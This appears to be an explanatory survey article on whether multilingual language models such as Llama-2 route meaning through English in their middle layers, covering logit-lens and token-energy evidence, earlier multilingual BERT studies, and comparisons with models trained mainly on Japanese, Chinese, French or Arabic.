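# English-centric and language-agnostic concept spaces in multilingual language models

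## What the question asks and what a language model's hidden states are

Multilingual language models are neural networks that continue text in many languages, usually after training on far more English than any other language. The standard example is Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. When a prompt pairs a few French words with their Chinese equivalents and ends with the French word "fleur" (flower), Llama-2 continues with 花, the correct Chinese character. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains any English. In between, the model represents the idea of a flower as numbers, and researchers disagree about whether this representation is close to the English word, close to a word in whichever language dominated training, or independent of any language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues,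 2024) introduced this test and found the English word "flower" partway through the computation, which started much of the current debate.

The answer matters in practice because a model that routes meaning through English may carry English vocabulary, grammar and metaphor into other languages. Wendler and colleagues suggest that it could also carry over subtler things, such as emotional stance. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites earlier work that found models writing in other languages prefer English-like constructions. Other languages can also affect how a model represents English. For *Double Trouble* (2026), researchers trained 40 models, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. In all 32 comparisons, the second language shifted the positions of English concepts, so "wedding dress", for instance, can lie at a different point between red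 and white.

Training a model only in English to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests also changes its behaviour in other languages. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Separating Tongue from Thought* that a representation shared across languages would explain this. If each language had its own space, the transfer would need another explanation, and developers would have less reason to rely on it.

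### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama-2). Common English words tend to get a token each, while words in other languages more often need several. For example, French "nuage" (cloud) can begin with the token "nu", so a model answering in French may produce "nu" before the rest of the word.

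The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer reads the vectors at the current position and at all earlier ones, computes an update, and adds it:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

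Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state, the vector at token position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the function layer $j$ computes. Papers also call hidden states latents, activations or residual-stream states. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer adds to. Because layers add to this vector instead of replacing it, an early layer's contribution stays available unless a later layer cancels it.

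To predict the next token, the model takes the last hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That gives each token $t$ a score $z_t$, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = U h, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. In the flower example, the row for 花 gives the highest score.

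A middle-layer hidden state has the same number of dimensions as a final one, so a researcher can also multiply it by $U$ and see which tokens score highest, a method called the logit lens. This method can miss information because a token's score depends only on how far the hidden state points along that token's row. The state can also have components in directions that hardly overlap with any row, which barely affect the probabilities but can still be used by later layers. A middle-layer state might therefore contain the concept of a flower, the fact that the answer should be in Chinese, and a good deal of context, but decode only as "flower".

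### What "thinking in English" can mean

The phrase "thinks in English" is often a loose metaphor. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 ERR News article saying that the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment, which is vivid but does not identify anything measurable.

The phrase can also refer to the language of the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "thinking language" in this sense, and *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical models, reports that one model reasoned mostly in English on Thai questions and mostly in Japanese on Japanese questions. This written reasoning is output, which the model produces through its last layer and unembedding matrix, so a model could write its reasoning in Japanese while its middle layers stayed close to English.

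English-centric and language-agnostic accounts disagree about the hidden states themselves, which carry no language label, so researchers have to infer one. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) treats the latent language, meaning the language a method assigns to a middle-layer state, as an unobserved variable, and notes that methods infer it from different evidence. The logit lens uses the words a state decodes into. Other methods collect hidden states from text in many languages and check which language's cluster the new state most resembles. A state can fall in the French cluster and still decode as an English word, so "Llama works in English" is at least two claims, one about what the states decode into and one about which cluster they resemble. A further claim behind these is that later layers depend on whatever is English about the state. Testing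 that requires an intervention, since observation shows only that the English is there.

### Earlier evidence from encoder models

Much of this argument is older than Llama-2. It began with multilingual BERT, a 12-layer encoder from Google. An encoder reads a whole passage at once, and this one learned to fill in masked words, whereas Llama-2 predicts the next word. Multilingual BERT was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, with no language labels and no instruction to match translations.

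Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained the model further to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, and then tested it on Hindi, which uses Devanagari. It labelled 91% of the words correctly without having seen any labelled Hindi. When it was trained on English and tested on Japanese, its accuracy was only 49%, so the amount shared varied widely between language pairs. They also took 5,000 English sentences with their German translations, computed the average difference between the two languages' vectors, and added it to the vector of each English sentence. In all but the bottom layers, the nearest German sentence was then the right translation more than half the time, so the vectors of the two languages were in different places but similarly arranged.

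Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) came to nearly the opposite view in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*. (An interlingua, an old goal of machine translation, is an intermediate representation of meaning that belongs to neither the source nor the target language.) They compared hidden states across languages using canonical correlation analysis, a statistical measure of how closely two sets of vectors correspond. They found that the model partitions its representations by language, more so in deeper layers.

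A vector could encode both language and meaning as the sum of two parts, one that marks the language and stays roughly constant across sentences, and one that carries the meaning. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, tested this by subtracting each language's average vector. A simple classifier's best accuracy at identifying the language fell from 96% to 85%. Guessing among the 73 languages in the test would score under 2%, so much of the information about language remained. Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, separated the parts more carefully. They repeatedly trained classifiers to recognise the language and removed the directions those classifiers relied on. This produced one subspace that separates languages and another meant to hold only meaning. *Looking for Clues of Language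 in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020) showed that the language part affects the model's output. When an English sentence's token vectors were shifted in one direction, the model produced a sentence of similar meaning in another language.

In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested which layers the sharing happens in. They reset pairs of layers to random values before training the model to parse English sentences. Resetting the bottom two layers lowered the parsing score by about 1 point in English and by nearly 16 points on average in other languages. Resetting the top two did not lower the score in the other languages. They concluded that the lower layers align languages with one another and the upper layers perform the task without regard to language. They noted that this does not fit the results of Singh and colleagues, who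 had studied a different task, and did not resolve the discrepancy.

*On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) starts with a model trained only on English, freezes its layers, and learns only new token vectors for a second language. The resulting model was competitive with models trained on many languages together. The experiment does not settle whether training on English produces abstractions that suit any language, or whether the new token vectors map the second language onto representations specific to English.

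### Five accounts and their predictions

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) summarises work on today's generative models, which suggests that early layers map the input into a shared space, middle layers operate in that space, and late layers project the result into the output language. Accounts differ over what the middle layers contain, and in one the space is not shared.

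The simplest possibility is literal internal translation, in which the model turns "fleur" into "flower", works in English, and translates the result into Chinese. The idea has some appeal because prompting a model to translate a question into English before answering can raise its scores. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) attributes to earlier work the claim that models convert their input into English to reason.

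Wendler and colleagues make the weaker claim that the models have a shared concept space biased towards English. On this view, the middle layers represent concepts, and the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to 花 because so much of the training data is in English. English would then be a pivot in meaning only, and the model would not form an English sentence internally. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) give English a larger role in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English.

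Without the bias, the shared space is neutral between languages. Dumas and colleagues formalize this by supposing that the hidden state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum $z_C + z_\ell$, with the two parts in orthogonal subspaces, so that either can change without affecting the other. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to translation. On this hypothesis, the model converts the source sentence into shared features and produces the target sentence from them, with no machinery for particular language pairs.

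On the training-mix account, the latent language is whichever language dominates the training text, so English has no special standing, and a model with two well-represented languages might use both. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) argues for this account using models with extra Japanese training. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) combine the account with the idea of a shared space. They propose a single hub for all languages, "scaffolded" by the dominant one, meaning that the hub's states decode to some extent into that language's words.

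The remaining possibility is that each language has its own concept space. The model would then represent the same concept separately in each language, and getting from "fleur" to 花 would require a mapping specific to French and Chinese.

The table gives each account's predictions for four kinds of experiment. Activation patching means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states to push the output towards a topic, and the predictions for it concern which language the vector should come from. A few of the predictions are explicit in the papers above, and the others follow from the accounts.

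| Account | Decoding middle layers into words | Copying hidden states between prompts | Steering | Changing the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal translation into English | English throughout, grammatical words included | States transfer between any two languages, and ambiguities of the English word go with them | Vectors from English text work best for every output language | English stays the intermediate language as long as it is the model's strongest |
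| Shared concept space biased towards English | English words for the concept rank first, though much of the state matches no word | Concept and output language can change separately | Vectors from any language work, English ones somewhat better | The bias shrinks as the share of English falls |
| Shared space neutral between languages | No language is consistently ahead | Concept and output language can change separately, and one concept's average over several languages still works | Vectors from all languages work about equally well | Little changes in the middle layers |
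| Latent languages set by the training mix | The dominant training language, or one of several depending on the input | Transfer works best between prompts with the same latent language | Vectors from the dominant language work best | The latent language changes with the mix |
| Separate spaces for each language | The input language, then the output language | A copied concept brings its language along, and an average over languages is unusable | Vectors work mainly in the language they came from | Data in one language does little for another |

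Neighbouring rows overlap a good deal. For example, English words in the middle layers of an English-dominated model are equally consistent with literal translation, a biased concept space and the training-mix account. Researchers also classify the existing results differently. Schut and colleagues count the Llama-2 study as evidence for a language-agnostic space, while *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) cites the same kind of logit-lens finding under English pivoting.

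Brinton and colleagues predicted that if a model represents languages in a shared space, the quality of a translation should depend on how well the model handles the source and target languages separately, with no additional effect from the particular pair. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, which has a more multilingual training mix, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. One term for the source language and one for the target explained 93% of the variation in Llama's scores and 88% in Aya's. This is strong evidence against separate machinery for each language pair. But a model that internally translated everything into English would produce much the same pattern, because its errors would come from one step into English and another out of it.

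## Reading an English-dominated model's middle layers as words

If a model goes through English when translating French into Chinese, an English word should appear in its intermediate layers. The logit lens is the simplest way to look for one. Interpretability researchers have used it since 2020, at first to see how GPT-2's prediction of the next word in an English text changes from layer to layer. In February 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied it to prompts in other languages and found English words in Llama-2's middle layers.

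Llama-2 is still useful for this question, though newer models have long overtaken it, because Meta published the language mix of its training text. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), lists 8.38% of the text as unidentified, part of which is program code. German is the largest identified language after English, with 0.17%. The training text totals two trillion tokens, so even the small Chinese share comes to about 2.6 billion. Few developers disclose such figures. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix behind widely used open models by having each model generate 100,000 sequences and counting the languages. The estimates leaned heavily towards English, so English-dominated models are still common.

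### How the logit lens works

The example prompt ends with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark, after which the Chinese word should come. To read layer 20, a researcher takes the hidden state at the last position, applies the model's final normalisation, and decodes the result with the unembedding matrix $U$, as if layer 20 were the last layer. Doing this at every layer gives a series of provisional next words. For this prompt, the early layers give nothing sensible, later ones give "flower", and the last gives 花.

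Training doesn't guarantee that the lens's output at the middle layers will make sense, because it only fits the final state to $U$. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. Its predictions would be just as good, but the lens would produce gibberish at the middle layers. The lens works as often as it does because each layer adds to a running vector, which makes it easy for a model to use the same coordinates throughout.

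*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that reading middle layers directly as words fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It offers an alternative, the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because its training pushes every layer's reading towards the final output. The correction could therefore learn to turn an English-looking state into a Chinese reading, erasing the evidence they were looking for.

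*The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that lens readings can be poorly calibrated in early layers. It uses only the last ten layers, and treats the readings as evidence of what a state decodes into, without assuming that the model depends on them. When the lens produces no word from an early layer, the layer may hold no prediction yet, or it may hold one in a form that $U$ cannot decode.

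### Prompts with one obvious answer

The lens returns tokens, and some tokens occur in more than one language. "An", for example, is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by writing prompts with a single obvious next word, which they could then look up in each language.

The experiments used three kinds of prompt. A translation prompt gives four words with their translations and then a fifth word without one, as in the "fleur" example. A repetition prompt pairs each word with itself, so the model only has to copy the fifth. A cloze prompt gives two solved examples and then a sentence with a gap. One such sentence describes something people often give as a gift and can find in gardens. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages.

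To choose the words, the researchers searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. They chose 139, mostly nouns. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian and dropped every word that starts with the same token as its English equivalent. For example, they dropped French "photographier" because it starts with "photo", as "photograph" does. That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

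The probability of a language $\ell$ at a given layer is the total probability of all tokens that could begin the right word $w_\ell$ in that language:

$$P(\ell \mid h) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t \mid h)$$

For a Chinese word and its English equivalent, this is close to reading off two tokens, though the set is generally wider. For "flower" it also includes "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a space in front. For 花 it includes the first byte of the character's encoding, because Llama-2 can also spell characters out byte by byte. The score can therefore include probability that belongs to other words. A state that favours "f" because the next word is "fish" would add a little to the score for "flower", and the first byte of 花 is also the first byte of some four thousand other characters. The scores for two languages need not add up to 1, because most of the vocabulary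 counts towards neither.

### Three phases

All three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) behaved alike on translation into Chinese and on Chinese cloze prompts. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability rose slowly, overtook the English word's, and shot up in the last five layers. In translation, the lens gave the input-language word, such as "fleur", zero probability at every layer.

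Wendler and colleagues also computed the entropy of the lens's readings, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\,\log_2 P(t)$$

Entropy would be just under 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. In layers 1–40 of the 70B model it was about 14 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 16,000 tokens. In layers 41–70 it was only 1–2 bits, or an even choice among two to four tokens, and English was more probable than Chinese. Entropy stayed low in layers 71–80, rising only slightly as probability shifted to Chinese.

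These curves follow only two words per prompt. To cover the rest of the vocabulary, the researchers mapped the 70B model's hidden states as it translated from German to Chinese, placing each state near the tokens it made probable. The English answers formed one cluster and the Chinese answers another. Each prompt's path passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one, which suggests that a state favouring "flower" also gives some probability to other English words. The map does not add independent evidence, because its distances come from the same lens probabilities as the curves.

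The progression from noise to English to the target language also held for German, French and Russian, with an exception on the repetition task. It appeared in Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, as well. Llama-2-7B also followed it when translating into Estonian, although its translations were much less accurate than those into the other languages.

More recently, Bayazit and colleagues repeated the translation test with no English in the prompts, on Llama-2-7B and two models with more multilingual training, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B. English words still competed strongly with words in the target language in Llama-2, but less so in Aya and least in Apertus, where the target language also overtook English at an earlier layer.

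In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) studied languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. When Llama-2-7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, the lens intermittently returned pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, in layers 20–29, before the word appeared in Hindi script. A plot that tracks only English and Hindi script would miss these pieces. It is also risky to assume that Latin letters mean English, since a Latin-letter fragment in a late layer may be a romanized word in the target language.

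### Token energy and the concept space

The lens always returns a complete set of probabilities, however little of the hidden state they depend on. Wendler and colleagues therefore measured how far each state points towards the vocabulary at all, a quantity they named token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

$v$ is the number of tokens and $u_t$ is the row of $U$ for token $t$. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and every token, and the denominator is the same average among the tokens themselves. The energy is 0 for a state at right angles to every token and 1, or 100%, for a state that lines up with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does.

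In the 70B model, token energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the readings changed from English to Chinese. The average squared cosine therefore more than doubled, from about 4% to about 9%.

The main argument against literal translation is the timing. In the middle layers, "flower" rose from negligible probability to first place while token energy hardly changed. The energy rose only when the model was about to produce Chinese. If the model had translated "fleur" into the English word and then started afresh from there, the hidden state should have moved close to the token vector for "flower" in the middle layers, and token energy should have risen with it.

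Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works in three spaces in turn. In the first phase, it builds a better representation of the input, for example by joining the fragments of a word, and the hidden state is nearly orthogonal to the output token vectors. In the second, the hidden state is in a concept space biased towards English, where the state for a flower lies near all the tokens that can express the idea. The state also carries context and the required output language, mostly in directions that have little effect on the next-token scores, which is why token energy is low. In the third phase, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information it no longer needs.

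The flatness of the token energy is better evidence for this picture than its low level. Even at the end, where the hidden state at the last position serves only to select the next token, token energy is only about 30%. Since a state can evidently represent a definite word at 30%, 20% is not low enough to show that the middle layers hold something other than words. Token energy is also measured over the whole vocabulary, so it does not show how much of the part that points towards tokens is specifically English.

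### A toy example with two axes

The account depends on a state being able to decode as English without being English. Wendler and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch of a sphere, on which one axis stands for language, one for the concept and one for everything else. The following toy example, with invented numbers, reduces it to two axes. The first coordinate is language, with English on the negative side and Chinese on the positive side. The second is the strength of the concept "flower". There are only two tokens:

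- "flower" = (−0.4, 0.9)
- 花 = (0.8, 0.6)

A state's score for a token is the dot product of their coordinates. The state (0, 5) contains much of the concept and has no language component. Its score for "flower" is 0 × (−0.4) + 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, and its score for 花 is 0 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. After the softmax, this lead of 1.5 gives English a probability of about 82%. If later layers add 3 on the language axis, the state becomes (3, 5), the scores become 3.3 for "flower" and 5.4 for 花, and Chinese gets about 89%.

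| Hidden state | What it contains | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 5) | the concept, leaning towards English | 5.3 | 1.4 | 98% |
| (0, 5) | the concept, no language | 4.5 | 3.0 | 82% |
| (1, 5) | the concept, leaning towards Chinese | 4.1 | 3.8 | 57% |
| (3, 5) | the concept, strongly Chinese | 3.3 | 5.4 | 11% |

The first three states all decode as "flower", although the first leans towards English and another already leans towards Chinese. An English top word therefore does not show whether the state itself is English. In the toy example, the first coordinate gives the language, but in a real model nobody knows in advance which of 8,192 dimensions to look along.

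The toy example also shows where the preference for English may come from. The state (0, 5) is neutral by construction, and it decodes as English only because the vector for "flower" contains more of the concept than the vector for 花. Wendler and colleagues make the same assumption in their sketch. If that is right, at least part of the English bias lies in the output vocabulary rather than in the concepts. A bias confined to the token vectors would mostly affect what the lens displays, along with the occasional English word that slips into the output, whereas a bias in the concepts could affect everything the model does with them.

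### Small angles and long vectors

Llama-2-70B exaggerates small differences much more than the toy model does. After normalisation, its hidden states have a length of about 90, and its token vectors have an average length of 1.52. A token's score is the product of these two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or roughly 137 times the cosine. If the cosine for "flower" exceeds the cosine for 花 by 0.01, "flower" scores about 1.4 points higher and is about four times as probable. English can therefore dominate the readings even when the hidden state is only slightly closer to the English token vectors.

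A token with a longer vector can also score higher without its direction being a better match. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Confusion Gate*, a study of models that slip into the wrong language, that tokens from languages with plenty of training data tend to have longer vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 6% of Latin-script tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 4.4% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 1.3% of tokens in other scripts.

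The lengths of token vectors in Llama-2-70B have a standard deviation of 0.23, about 15% of the average. If an average token scores 20, a token at the same angle whose vector is one standard deviation longer scores 23, which makes it about twenty times as probable. If Llama-2 resembles its successor, differences in length would explain little of why "flower" gets a higher probability than 花, though they could explain more for languages such as Hindi. Length doesn't affect token energy, which uses only the angles.

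The lens also cannot detect directions that match no token. In the toy example, a third coordinate for "answer in Chinese" could take any value without changing either token's score, as long as both tokens have a zero there.

Other methods can detect information about the input language that the lens may miss. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise the language of a sentence from a single hidden state. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy across the layers, compared with 20% for guessing among the five languages. Kim and Lee used whole sentences and a newer model, so the comparison with Llama-2 is loose. Still, given their result, the hidden states probably retain information about the input language even when the lens gives its words no probability.

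### Tokenisation and the repetition task

In German, French and Russian, the lens showed an English phase even on the repetition task, where the model only has to copy a word and should not need English. This phase was weaker than on the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to understand the prompt before it can tell that the task is to copy, and that it reaches this understanding only in the concept space. On Chinese repetition prompts, by contrast, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose at least as fast as that of its English equivalent.

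The researchers attribute this to tokenisation. All the Chinese words in the test are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. When a Russian word has no token of its own, the model has to begin with a fragment that many other words share, and no row of $U$ stands for the whole word. The researchers chose only words whose English equivalent does have its own row. A state that holds only the concept, with no bias towards English, would therefore still have an obvious English token to align with and no Russian one.

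*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) provides some independent support for an effect of this kind. It reports that models assign a string significantly more probability when it is a single token than when the tokeniser splits it, and that the gap grows during training. Most of its experiments used fairly small models trained only on English.

Estonian fits this explanation less well. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, so the English phase should be strongest for Estonian. But on the repetition task, Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did, so whole-word tokens cannot be the only thing that shortens the English phase. The scoring method may also contribute, because nearly every Estonian word is scored from fragments, and a short fragment can be probable for unrelated reasons.

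The vocabulary is also a product of English-heavy text. Llama-2 reuses the first Llama's tokeniser. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which infers a tokeniser's training data from its merge rules, estimates the share of Chinese, Arabic and Hindi in that tokeniser's data at 0.0%. Llama 3 has a larger vocabulary, and nearly half the text used to learn the added tokens was not in English. A newer model therefore differs from Llama-2 in both vocabulary and training mix, and either could explain a weaker English phase.

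### From single words to sentences

Every prompt in the study asks for one word, usually a noun, with one right answer. Wendler and colleagues call this setting toy-like and say they meant it to show that the phenomenon exists. It leaves out most of what translating into English would involve, such as word order, tense, articles and prepositions. Finding "flower" in the middle layers is therefore equally consistent with a full English sentence and with a bare concept without grammar.

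Grammatical words would help to distinguish these, but the evidence on them is mixed. In open-ended French text, Schut and colleagues found that nouns tend to decode as English in the middle layers while other parts of speech often do not, which is evidence against the model forming a complete English sentence. Qian and Scherrer used the lens on Gemma-3-4B, a 2025 model from Google, and found that English function words became more probable in the middle layers and then less probable. However, their prompts asked for translations, and they applied the lens at the position just before the first word of the answer, so those words may reflect a tendency to start in English more than an English version of the sentence.

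## Models trained mainly or equally on Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic

If English words appear in Llama-2's middle layers only because English dominates its training text, a model trained mostly on Japanese should show Japanese words there instead. Researchers can test this using existing models that specialise in languages other than English. However, these models differ in more than the language of their training text, so other factors may explain any differences in their middle layers.

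*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-2 with eight models trained mainly or equally on Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic, two for each language. The same group's 2024 preprint, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, covers only Japanese models but includes some experiments that the 2025 paper does not.

### Continued training and balanced training

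For each language, one of the two models started as an English-dominated model, either Llama-2 or Mistral, and its developers continued training it mostly or entirely on text in the new language. The other model's developers trained it from scratch on a more even mix of languages.

| Model | Parameters | Training | English | Specialised language | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7B and 13B | from scratch | 89.7% | 0.1% (Japanese) | 10.2% |
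| Swallow | 13B | continued from Llama-2 | 10% | 90% (Japanese) | 0% |
| LLM-jp-3 | 13B | from scratch | 45.8% | 48.6% (Japanese) | 7.4% |
| ChineseLLaMA2 | 13B | continued from Llama-2 | 0% | 100% (Chinese) | 0% |
| Baichuan2 | 13B | from scratch | undisclosed | undisclosed (Chinese) | undisclosed |
| Claire-Mistral | 7B | continued from Mistral | 0% | 100% (French) | 0% |
| Lucie | 7B | from scratch | 33.3% | 32.1% (French) | 34.6% |
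| SambaLingo-Arabic | 7B | continued from Llama-2 | 25% | 75% (Arabic) | 0% |
| Jais | 6.7B | from scratch | 59.0% | 29.4% (Arabic) | 11.6% |

The percentages for the continued-training models cover only the added text, so they understate how much of these models' total training text is English. According to the preprint, Swallow's developers added 100 billion tokens to Llama-2's two trillion. Across both stages, about 4% of the training text is Japanese and about 86% is English.

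The balanced models also vary in their mix of languages. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, and a third of Lucie's text is neither English nor French. The percentages for LLM-jp-3 add up to 101.8%, so at least one must be wrong. *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025) studies a smaller version of the model and lists 950 billion English tokens and 592 billion Japanese tokens in its corpus. Both sets of figures could be roughly right if the developers repeated Japanese text during training.

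### Scoring words that take several tokens

Wendler and colleagues scored a word by the tokens that could begin it. This works poorly for telling Japanese from Chinese, because the two languages share many characters. "Principle", for example, is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in simplified Chinese, which have the same first character. Zhong and colleagues therefore scored whole words. They took words that mean the same in both languages but are written differently from a database that compares Japanese and Chinese vocabulary. GPT-4 then translated the words into English and French, and the researchers corrected its mistakes. The final list has 166 items.

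To score 原則 at layer 20, they read the probability of its first token with the logit lens. They then appended that token to the prompt, read the probability of the next token at the same layer, and multiplied the results. For a word $w$ made up of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the probability at layer $i$ is:

$$P_i(w) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P_i(x_k \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities distinguishes 原則 from 原则, but it gives lower scores to words that the tokeniser splits into many pieces. If every token has a probability of 0.6, a one-token word scores 0.6 and a three-token word scores 0.22. Llama-2 encodes many characters as three byte tokens each, so a two-character word can need six tokens and would score 0.05. The penalty is probably larger in practice, because a single byte has no meaning and a middle layer is unlikely to assign it a high probability.

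The Japanese models also have better vocabularies for Japanese. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, Swallow 43,176, and LLM-jp-v2.0, which the preprint used, 96,867. Part of the difference between Llama-2 and the Japanese models could therefore come from the tokenisers. Appending the first token also indicates the word's language, so the later factors mostly measure how easily a layer completes a word that has already begun.

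### Which languages the middle layers decode into

The cloze prompts were in each model's specialised language. One Japanese prompt describes an art of sound, and the answer is 音楽 (music). Llama-2 showed English in its intermediate layers for every language tested. In the continued-training models, the specialised language appeared from early layers on, but most of these models still gave English a higher probability than the specialised language. The balanced models mainly showed the specialised language, with very little English.

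On its own, this result is weak evidence that LLM-jp-3 works in Japanese, because the prompt and the answer are Japanese too. A model that knows Japanese well may reach the answer in fewer layers. But the result does count against the idea that English is a necessary step, and against the idea that the largest training language is always the latent one. Jais was trained on far more English than Arabic, yet Zhong and colleagues report no English phase for it.

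The only exception they mention among the balanced models is Lucie, which sometimes gave English answers a higher probability than French ones. They suspect this is because some of the English answers in the word list are also French words with a similar meaning, so probability that belongs to French would count towards English. They also could not check GPT-4's Arabic translations. If GPT-4 chose uncommon words, the scores for Arabic would be too low.

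Translation between two languages other than Japanese is a better test of a Japanese model, because Japanese is then neither the source nor the target language. When the task was to translate French "préparation" into Chinese (准备), Llama-2's middle layers gave "prepar", the beginning of the English word. LLM-jp-3's gave 準備, the Japanese word, and Swallow's gave both.

Zhong and colleagues then tried all combinations of English, French, Chinese and Japanese as source and target. In both Japanese models, the probability of Japanese rose in the earlier middle layers when the source was closer to Japanese, and in the later ones when the target was. Swallow used English and Japanese together throughout, while LLM-jp-3 tended to use one at a time and switch partway through. The researchers call this switch a "Probabilistic Cascade", in which the latent language nearer the source rises first, then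 the one nearer the target, then the target itself. A French-to-Chinese translation would go through English, then Japanese. They found the same pattern in Baichuan2.

Japanese is "closer" to Chinese mostly in characters and vocabulary, since the two languages are unrelated and have very different grammar. English and French also share an alphabet and thousands of words. If the token vectors for 準備 and 准备 point in similar directions, a state that is moving towards the Chinese word will give the Japanese one some probability on the way. The lens would then show Japanese even if the model never represented anything specifically Japanese. One could separate the two explanations by having LLM-jp-3 translate into a language such as Korean, which resembles Japanese in grammar but uses another script.

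The language labels are also uncertain, because 準備 is both the Japanese spelling and the traditional Chinese one used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. This hardly matters for LLM-jp-3, since Inaba and colleagues count only 0.3 billion Chinese tokens in its corpus. In a Chinese model such as Baichuan2, a word that looks Japanese could well be Chinese.

The preprint also reports a result that does not fit the similarity rule. Japanese was more probable when Swallow translated from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese. The researchers suggest that Swallow's training text may have contained lists of French and Chinese word pairs, but they could not confirm this.

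### Questions about "our country"

If a model's middle layers lean towards English, they may also lean towards facts that are common in English text. Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the name of its highest mountain. They first named the country in each question, using the United States in English and Japan in Japanese, and recorded the model's answers. They then replaced the country's name with "our country" and tracked the probabilities of the two recorded answers across layers.

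One Japanese prompt asks for the official language of "our country". Llama-2's middle layers first gave English. Japanese appeared later, but the final answer was 英語, the Japanese word for English. Swallow and LLM-jp-3 reached 日本語 (Japanese) much earlier. Across all the Japanese questions, Llama-2 favoured the American answer through most of the middle layers and moved to the Japanese one only near the end. When the prompts were in English, all three models favoured the American answer. The Chinese, French and Arabic models gave similar results.

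"Our country" is ambiguous, so an American answer is not always a mistake. One example in the preprint avoids this ambiguity by naming Japan. It is a question in Japanese about which month the new school term starts there, and the correct answer is April, the fourth month. Llama-2's middle layers favoured nine, for September, and only the last layers gave four. Nine appeared once in Swallow, at layer 36, and never in LLM-jp.

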